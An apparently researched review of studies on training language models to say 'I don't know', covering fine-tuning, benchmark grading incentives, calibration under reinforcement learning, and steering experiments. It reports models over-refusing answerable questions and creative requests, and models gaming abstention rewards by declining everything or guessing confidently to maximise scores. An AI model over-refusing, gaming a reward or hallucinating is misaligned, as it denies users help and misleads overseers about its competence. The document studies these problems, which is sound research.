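A model that had only learned which training questions go with "I don't know" should have no basis for using the phrase selectively on a new subject. If a model did use it selectively, that would suggest it had learned to connect the phrase with something the subjects share, such as an internal signal of familiarity like the one in the base version of Gemma 2.

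The results on transfer are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained models on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the rest. They measured average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident about are right. On new subjects in a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 77 with R-Tuning, up from 64 with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored 75, down from 78. When they trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on a sixth. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that more varied training strengthens.

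Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They fine-tuned assistant models on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested them on Natural Questions, which come from a different source. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often Llama 3 8B declined to answer and how accurate its remaining answers were.

| Fine-tuning | TriviaQA: declined | TriviaQA: accuracy when answering | Natural Questions: declined | Natural Questions: accuracy when answering |
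|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% | 0% | 40% |
| None, with an instruction to admit ignorance | 25% | 72% | 30% | 45% |
| Correct answers only | 7% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
| "I don't know" where the model was wrong | 41% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

On TriviaQA, training with "I don't know" made the model more accurate on the questions it still answered. On Natural Questions, it declined more than half the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than the original model was on all of them. Those answers were still more accurate than after training on correct answers alone, so the refusals may have offset some damage from fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B transferred better, with its accuracy when answering rising from 29% to 37% on Natural Questions. For both models, however, a plain instruction in the prompt did as well or better with fewer refusals.

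### Shortcuts that look like self-knowledge

Even successful transfer would not prove that a model had learned to use its own uncertainty. It could have learned to decline questions that look difficult, such as those containing rare names, which occur in every subject. Zhang and colleagues' labels would allow this shortcut, because the questions that the LLaMA models got wrong were often hard for models in general. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, its answers usually varied more on the ones that the LLaMA models had got wrong. A stricter test would train a model on labels based on another model's mistakes and check whether its refusals became less accurate.

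Familiarity with a name can be another shortcut. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two. Or it may name Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned almost nothing. To tell them apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the false answer relied on what the model had learned about the person.

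Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned models to decline questions they had answered wrongly and answer those they had got right. The fine-tuned models declined 82% of test questions in the Portland group but only 33% in the Chicago group. The models' internal activity for the Chicago errors largely overlapped with their activity for correct answers, so fine-tuning had little difference to use in teaching them when to decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper resembles these errors. Such errors are also more common for popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

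Liu and colleagues describe a way to control what a model knows during training by first teaching it invented facts through a small, removable set of additional parameters. With those parameters in place, they train a second set to perform a task, such as answering questions, then remove the first. The training can pair the same question with different answers, depending on which invented facts are in place, so the wording alone does not determine the right reply. They can also leave some invented facts untaught and train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about them. They report that the question-answering skill learned this way carried over to the model's real knowledge.

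### Refusing questions the model could answer

Training a model to decline questions it can't answer often makes it decline questions it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues trace part of this over-refusal to conflicting labels. Two questions may produce almost the same internal activity, but if the model happened to get one right and the other wrong, the training examples teach it to answer the first and decline the second. The model cannot easily learn to treat them differently and may end up declining both.

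The labels can also become outdated during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and with confidence. Among multiple-choice questions where the model had given the correct answer a probability below one half, this raised that probability on 69%. An "I don't know" label based on the original model would therefore discourage some correct answers that fine-tuning was making more likely. Their method, CRaFT, drops questions on which the model is improving and favors refusal examples that the model answers wrongly and with low confidence. It usually achieved a better balance of right and wrong answers than the basic procedure, but on TriviaQA the Llama 3 model trained with CRaFT still answered only 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% before fine-tuning.

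The models that Becker and colleagues trained show the same trade-off on matched sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Recall Rewrite raised refusals of questions about invented concepts from 44% to 66%, but their precision figures imply that refusals of the matching answerable questions also rose, from about 12% to 27%. In the set built around search queries with an invented noun, false refusals rose from about 24% to 47%. The model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where lacking factual knowledge is rarely a good reason to refuse.

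### How the habit can disappear

A model may learn to admit ignorance only when the prompt instructs it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

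Zhu and colleagues conclude that training a model to always answer can also undermine its existing ability to refuse. When they told Llama 3 8B to admit ignorance, it declined to answer 33% of a set of multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning on correct answers alone, it declined none. This evidence is indirect, because the original refusals came from an instruction rather than earlier fine-tuning, and the prompts may have differed too.

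Later training does not always have this effect. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B and found that the model declined 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferred answers and 229 after reinforcement learning. The effect evidently depends on what the later training favours.

Training can also teach a model to produce the words of a refusal without reliably teaching it to withhold the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images and found that post-training could raise the refusal rate almost to the maximum when the image did not contain the answer. But in some replies, the model said it could not answer and then attempted an answer anyway.

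### How fine-tuning builds safety refusals

Safety refusals seem to develop similarly to knowledge refusals in Gemma 2, with pretraining supplying the concepts and fine-tuning linking them to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned separate concepts of particular harms during pretraining, and that fine-tuning joined them into a general "harmful request" feature, which promotes refusal.

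Developers can reuse the same safety examples for many models, but examples of admitting ignorance have to match what each model has learned.

Training a model for one kind of refusal may still affect the other. Son and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the answerable and unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful and harmless requests. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more on a general tendency to decline, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer.

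When Son and colleagues trained models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and then to refuse harmful requests, the models learned both and kept most of their general ability. Models trained in the reverse order refused harmful requests at high rates but became much worse at general tasks and factual questions.

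## How rewards and grading push models to answer or abstain

Supervised fine-tuning requires developers to pair "I don't know" with questions the model can't answer, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply. The relative scores for "I don't know", a right answer and a wrong answer determine whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to admit ignorance. Most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer.

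### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the question, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

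How much a model gains by guessing depends on the question format. If it knows nothing about the answers, guessing gains 10 points on average on 40 four-option questions, but only about 0.1 points on 40 birthdays. An incentive that small can't explain much by itself, but a model that has learned to answer where guessing raises its score might also answer where guessing hardly helps. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes an experiment by Yin and co-workers that fits this idea. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training involved no tools.

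A benchmark affects a model only through how developers use it. They may train on the same problems with the same scoring, which changes the model directly, or compare finished versions and release the one with the highest score. Kalai and colleagues' proof about the incentive applies in both cases, but they do not measure how much either practice contributes to hallucination.

### A penalty for wrong answers

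Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer held at 60% then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer held at 90% has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.)

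| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model is 90% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

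Kalai and colleagues note that some exams, such as India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, which most earlier penalties for hallucination did not do. When a test hides its penalty, no single model is best, because a cautious model does well under a harsh penalty and a bold model does well under a mild one. When the prompt states the threshold, one model can adapt to each threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

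The version in *Nature* instead gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives back 1, 0 and −3, so the best policy is the same.

### What the leading benchmarks rewarded

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two widely used leaderboards. The others were SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. On SWE-bench, a model that submits a program that fails its tests gets the same score as one that admits it could not find a repair.

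The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help with the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not make up for the lack of credit for abstaining, because a model can be well calibrated without ever abstaining. Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still raises a model's expected score when its search fails.

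*The Missing "I Don't Know"* supports the proposal and extends it. It recommends that benchmarks record right, wrong and abstained replies separately, publish abstention rates and calibration, and break the results down by capability. It also acknowledges that developers' honesty training has already reduced the problem, which counts against the stronger claim by Kalai and colleagues that only changing the main benchmarks can solve it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions when the leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

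### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Right-or-wrong rewards can also distort the confidence a model would need to judge whether it has passed a threshold for answering. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Sampling from these probabilities makes it right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while always giving the likelier answer makes it right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore favours moving all the probability to one answer, although this makes the model 100% confident and only 60% accurate. The log loss used in pretraining would heavily penalise this overconfidence.

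OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with a calibration error of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the error rose to 0.074. Kalai and colleagues reprint this result. The comparison covers one model and one kind of question, and OpenAI did not test which part of the later training caused the increase.

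More recent comparisons apply several training methods to the same starting model. Xie and colleagues reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained the original model on the same data with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
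| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but neither method raised the calibration error in this experiment. The released model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment has no baseline free of reinforcement learning. It is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

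The same study shows why extreme probabilities are a practical problem. Xie and colleagues used a program that let the model consult documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the released model consulted documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values lay between those thresholds. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. A developer would have the same difficulty adjusting how often the released model abstained.

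*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares models before and after one of these stages. In four families of open models, multiple-choice confidence rose relative to accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers, while accuracy hardly changed. With a single temperature correction for each model, calibration error and AUROC were nearly the same before and after the later training. That training had made the probabilities more extreme without much affecting their order, which agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues found when they raised the temperature of an early Anthropic model.

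In models that reason before answering, the effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions through supervised fine-tuning. Another learned through reinforcement learning based on whether its final answers were correct. The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and was trained to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

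Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They tested whether confidence measured before the model began writing predicted which problems it would solve. They also had the model write many solutions to each problem, then compared the most common answer among all of them with the most common answer among the most confident tenth. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

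| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to start out more confident on problems it would fail. Once it had committed to an approach, its confidence began to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The distilled model showed the opposite pattern, and late in its reasoning it was more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. The supervised model's confidence during reasoning was the most useful for stopping bad attempts early.

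An AUROC of 0.320 still carries information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680, higher than any other figure in that column. The measure covers only the first token, so it may partly reflect how fixed the model's opening words have become. The gain from selecting confident solutions comes from comparing attempts at the same problem, so it does not show that the model could tell which problems to decline. The study tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on mathematics, but it gives a reason to let a reasoning model work on a problem before it decides whether to abstain.

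### Rewarding confidence and abstention

Developers can change the reward instead of correcting the damage afterwards. Damani and co-workers (2025) had a model state a probability *q* along with its answer, and used the reward

a − (q − a)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating exactly that probability, and its expected reward is then p². It gains by finding better answers and by being honest about their chances. But this reward gives no reason to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly marked as 10%, still earns 0.01 on average, which is more than an "I don't know" that scores zero.

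A reward with three values can favour abstention. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK", where t is a confidence threshold. They trained Qwen3-14B in twelve runs, varying the thresholds and how the training compared replies. None of the changes they tested consistently improved the results.

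Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. They compared this judge with a simpler filter based on the original model's P(True), the probability it gives to its own answer being true. On TriviaQA, the judge released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The filter released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On Natural Questions, the judge did better than the filter but worse than abstaining on every question. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions each, so training on more questions might have given a different result. Terven and colleagues note that the earlier TruthRL paper, whose method also scores right answers, errors and abstentions separately, reported gains with different data and settings.

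Rewarding abstention has a built-in difficulty because a model can raise its score without learning what it knows. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4. If it learns to abstain on everything, its average rises to 0. If it instead learns to answer only the questions it can get right, its average rises to 0.5. Abstaining on everything therefore achieves nearly 90% of the possible improvement, even though the model has learned nothing about its own knowledge.

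Such a model may also stop learning. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the others. When every reply is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and no reply is strengthened. Moon cites work by Che and co-workers in which training with an abstention option could collapse into always abstaining. The opposite failure is also possible, because the reward can't strengthen abstention if the model never abstains during training. Supervised examples could help by first making "I don't know" a likely reply.

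A single model also has trouble learning several thresholds. Moon reports that Wu and co-workers put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning and found that it hardly affected the model's decisions. Mohamadi and co-workers found that a single model responded weakly when it had to handle several penalties. Models they trained separately for each penalty did better at high penalties than a confidence threshold applied from outside.

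### Whether models follow a stated rule

A user can put payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, without training the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this with simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, using PopQA, which includes many obscure questions. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

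Their own prompt set the score at 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. It also required a confidence figure and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 99% | 5% |
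| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 47% | 88% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 35.5% | 81% | 64% |

The plain instruction made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B abstained even more, answering only 0.2% of questions. Announcing a reward for abstaining was the most effective part of the longer prompt, and asking the model for its confidence helped prevent indiscriminate abstention.

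However, GPT-5 mini did not maximise its score under these payoffs. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering beats the 0.4 points for abstaining only when *p* is above 70%. The model was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, so it would have earned more by abstaining on every question.

In the study published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues similarly found that four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but evidently not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold must have been right.

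Moon tested whether smaller open models respond at all to an instruction to abstain below a threshold. The main set had 12 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training in four families. The prompt used the wording from *Nature*, which includes this instruction and the score for abstaining. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions.

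| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With "I abstain" line, t = 50% | With "I abstain" line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

The extra line had a large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 models on average abstained slightly *less* at the stricter threshold. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. A researcher who saw only the jump to over 90% might conclude that the models were following the scoring rule.

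A model could still rationally abstain at an almost constant rate if it thought nearly all its answers were more likely wrong than right. But a model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right on a question should not decline it at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Under the rule alone, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. Moon's design could not rule out that changing the threshold altered the models' beliefs about their answers.

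To test whether poor self-assessment was the problem, Moon told models how likely their answers were to be right. Each prompt showed a model its own answer, stated that it had, for example, a 70% chance of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model following the rule would give that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means perfect compliance and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Even a model that can apply the rule to a stated probability may not apply it to its own uncertainty. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but with the "I abstain" line, its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

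A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon converted P(True) into a probability using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, it released answers to 17% of questions, with 82% right, and at 90%, it released answers to 4%, with 89% right. The conversion did not always transfer to new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than always abstaining.

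Training a model to follow the threshold was less successful. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But at a threshold of 75%, both versions went from answering almost no questions to answering over 90% of them when Moon preceded the question with a request to answer in a few words.

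Moon also trained a control on labels based on a different model's knowledge. The version trained on OLMo 3's own labels was no better than this control at choosing which questions to answer, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on another model's, though this result comes from one training run.

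These experiments cover only short factual questions and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Under the plain rule, OLMo 2 32B scored well above what it would have scored by always abstaining, and in three model families the larger model responded more to a supplied probability. The results may therefore not apply to frontier models, which did adjust to the threshold in the *Nature* study.

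### What scores reveal about current models

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that training for reasoning makes models less willing to abstain. It reported that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in fields the models had specifically trained on. Longer reasoning also made abstention worse, as the models used the extra text to invent missing information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that the 24% average comes from only two pairs of models. Many of the questions lacked a detail or rested on a false assumption, so the results are weaker evidence about questions that a better-informed model could answer, and they are best read as a baseline for models of that time.

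AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures abstention more directly. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When Jackson and co-workers introduced the test in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

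The test also measures a model's hallucination rate. Among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future quoted rates from spring 2026 of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have released newer models since.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or 37% of all questions, and abstained on only about 6%. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. Live in the Future puts the ratio at 1.51 because it divides 86 by 57, but the 86% covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

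Hallucination rate and error rate can therefore rank models differently. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on most of the rest, with the same 86% hallucination rate, would be wrong on under 9% of questions. A model that knew 40% and had a hallucination rate of 36% would be wrong on 22%, even though it is better at recognising or admitting what it doesn't know.

Ranking models by accuracy ignores the difference between a wrong answer and an abstention. On SimpleQA, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). If a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. With a penalty of 3 points per error, they would score −201 and −56. A model that always abstained would score 0 under either penalty, which is higher than both.

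A model's error rate may also fall without any change in what it knows. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 52% of all questions when it received only the question, and on about 6% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Its share of right answers also fell, from 45% to 23%. The instruction made the model much less likely to mislead a user, but also much less useful. The researchers could tell how many of its abstentions were unnecessary only by making it guess.

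## Whether internal uncertainty causes the abstention

When prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini declined most of the questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. This doesn't establish whether an internal state of uncertainty caused it to decline, because the wording of the prompt might have made a refusal likely whatever the model's confidence.

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that models abstain because their confidence is low (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Ling, Liu and colleagues, however, argue that models often imitate the surface pattern of abstaining when a prompt gives them the option (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025, revised 2026).

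### Confidence and a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a process with two stages. The model first forms an answer with some confidence *C*. It then compares *C* with a threshold *T* and tends to abstain if *C* is lower. The switch is gradual, so they describe it with a curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ))

Here τ sets how gradual the switch is. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated a threshold of about 77% and a τ of about 20 percentage points. On these figures, the model abstains 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%, and 27% of the time when its confidence is 97%.

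The study had four phases and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice and corrected it for overconfidence using 1,000 other questions. They measured confidence before giving the model the option to abstain because a later measurement might already reflect its decision.

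The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

Kumaran and colleagues then compared confidence with three other possible explanations for the abstentions. One was the question's difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Another was how closely the question matched text on Wikipedia. The last was its topic and wording, summarised in ten numbers. When the researchers put all of these into one equation, the effect of first-phase confidence was about ten times that of any other single factor. (The coefficients printed for confidence alone would put the even-odds point at 56%. Those for the full equation give 77%.)

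### How much confidence explains

Confidence was the best of these predictors, but not a strong one. The researchers scored the predictors with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a prediction based only on the overall abstention rate and 1 for a perfect prediction. Confidence alone scored 0.106, so it reduced the log loss in predicting GPT-4o's choices by about a tenth. Difficulty scored 0.019, the match with Wikipedia 0.005, and topic and wording 0.017. The ten numbers used for topic and wording captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' full numerical descriptions, so a model could have relied on cues that these numbers left out.

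Other internal signals evidently contributed. GPT-4o's stated confidence helped predict its abstentions even after the researchers controlled for its answer probabilities. In Gemma 3 27B, activity just before the first-phase answer predicted later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 after they controlled for both kinds of confidence. The researchers do not know what this additional signal represents.

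Low confidence can also cause abstentions that are not well chosen. GPT-4o got 637 questions right in the first phase and 300 in the second. If it would otherwise have repeated its first answers, it would have got about 337 of the 566 questions it declined right. A random 566 questions would have included about 361 that it would have got right. The table gives estimates for all four models, calculated the same way from the study's counts.

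| Model | Abstained | Right among answers given | Estimated right among questions declined | Confidence at which abstaining is as likely as answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 71% | 59% | 68% |

The estimates are approximate because the fifth option sometimes changed which of the other four a model preferred. GPT-4o's first choice remained the strongest of those four on 82% of the questions.

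The prompt probably contributed to these high rates. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The two-stage account could describe Llama as having a very low threshold. But without Llama, the results describe how confidence works in models that abstain fairly often, and do not show that low confidence generally leads to abstention.

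### Changing the internal state

The third phase tested cause and effect by steering Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly: 25 on which it had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They took the difference in average internal activity between the two groups as a direction, which they then added to or subtracted from the model's activity. Even at the strongest setting, the change was only 6% of the activity's usual size.

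Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Averaged over eleven middle layers, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less between these two settings, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the cautious version was only slightly better at choosing which questions to answer.

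The steering may have changed the model's confidence in an answer, its tendency to choose the fifth option, or both, because the two groups used to find the steering direction differed on both measures. The strong-preference group averaged 64% confidence in the answer and 12% in abstaining, compared with 29% and 27% in the other group.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so a large enough shift towards the abstention option is itself an abstention. The calculation therefore can't show that a change in confidence came before the abstention.

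A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), largely avoids this problem because it took the steering direction from prompts that did not mention abstention. Gemma 4 31B answered a question and then separately stated its confidence. Kumaran compared the model's activity just after the answer on 100 questions with high stated confidence and 100 with low stated confidence, and removed the part of the difference shared with answer probabilities. Later, the model saw its own answer and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Steering towards low confidence at that point made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

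This is better evidence that an internal state causes abstention, but the state may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe predicted correctness with 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

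That conclusion makes the steering result less surprising, since a direction that represents readiness to stand by an answer should affect whether the model withholds it. But Kumaran also derived a separate direction from answer probabilities, which track correctness more closely, and that direction changed abstention too. So both kinds of signal seem to affect the decision.

### Instructions and misleading cues

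In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Predicting abstention from the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, and adding the model's first-phase confidence raised this to 0.24. However, the model was cautious, and when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%.

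Abstention in this phase depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With seven of the 20, abstention did not rise above 80% even at that threshold. The main Gemma result therefore shows what the model can do with a favourable prompt. Other studies have found little response to such instructions. The threshold had little effect on Moon's smaller models, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models hardly abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100 points.

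In an independent test, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) had models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose past results they could see. Because the models passed instead of writing "I don't know", a learned habit of writing that phrase can't easily explain their decisions to pass. After allowing for visible features of the questions, Ackerman found correlations of up to nearly 0.5 between a model's decisions and its earlier uncertainty about the answer, and of no more than 0.3 between its decisions and whether its earlier answer was right.

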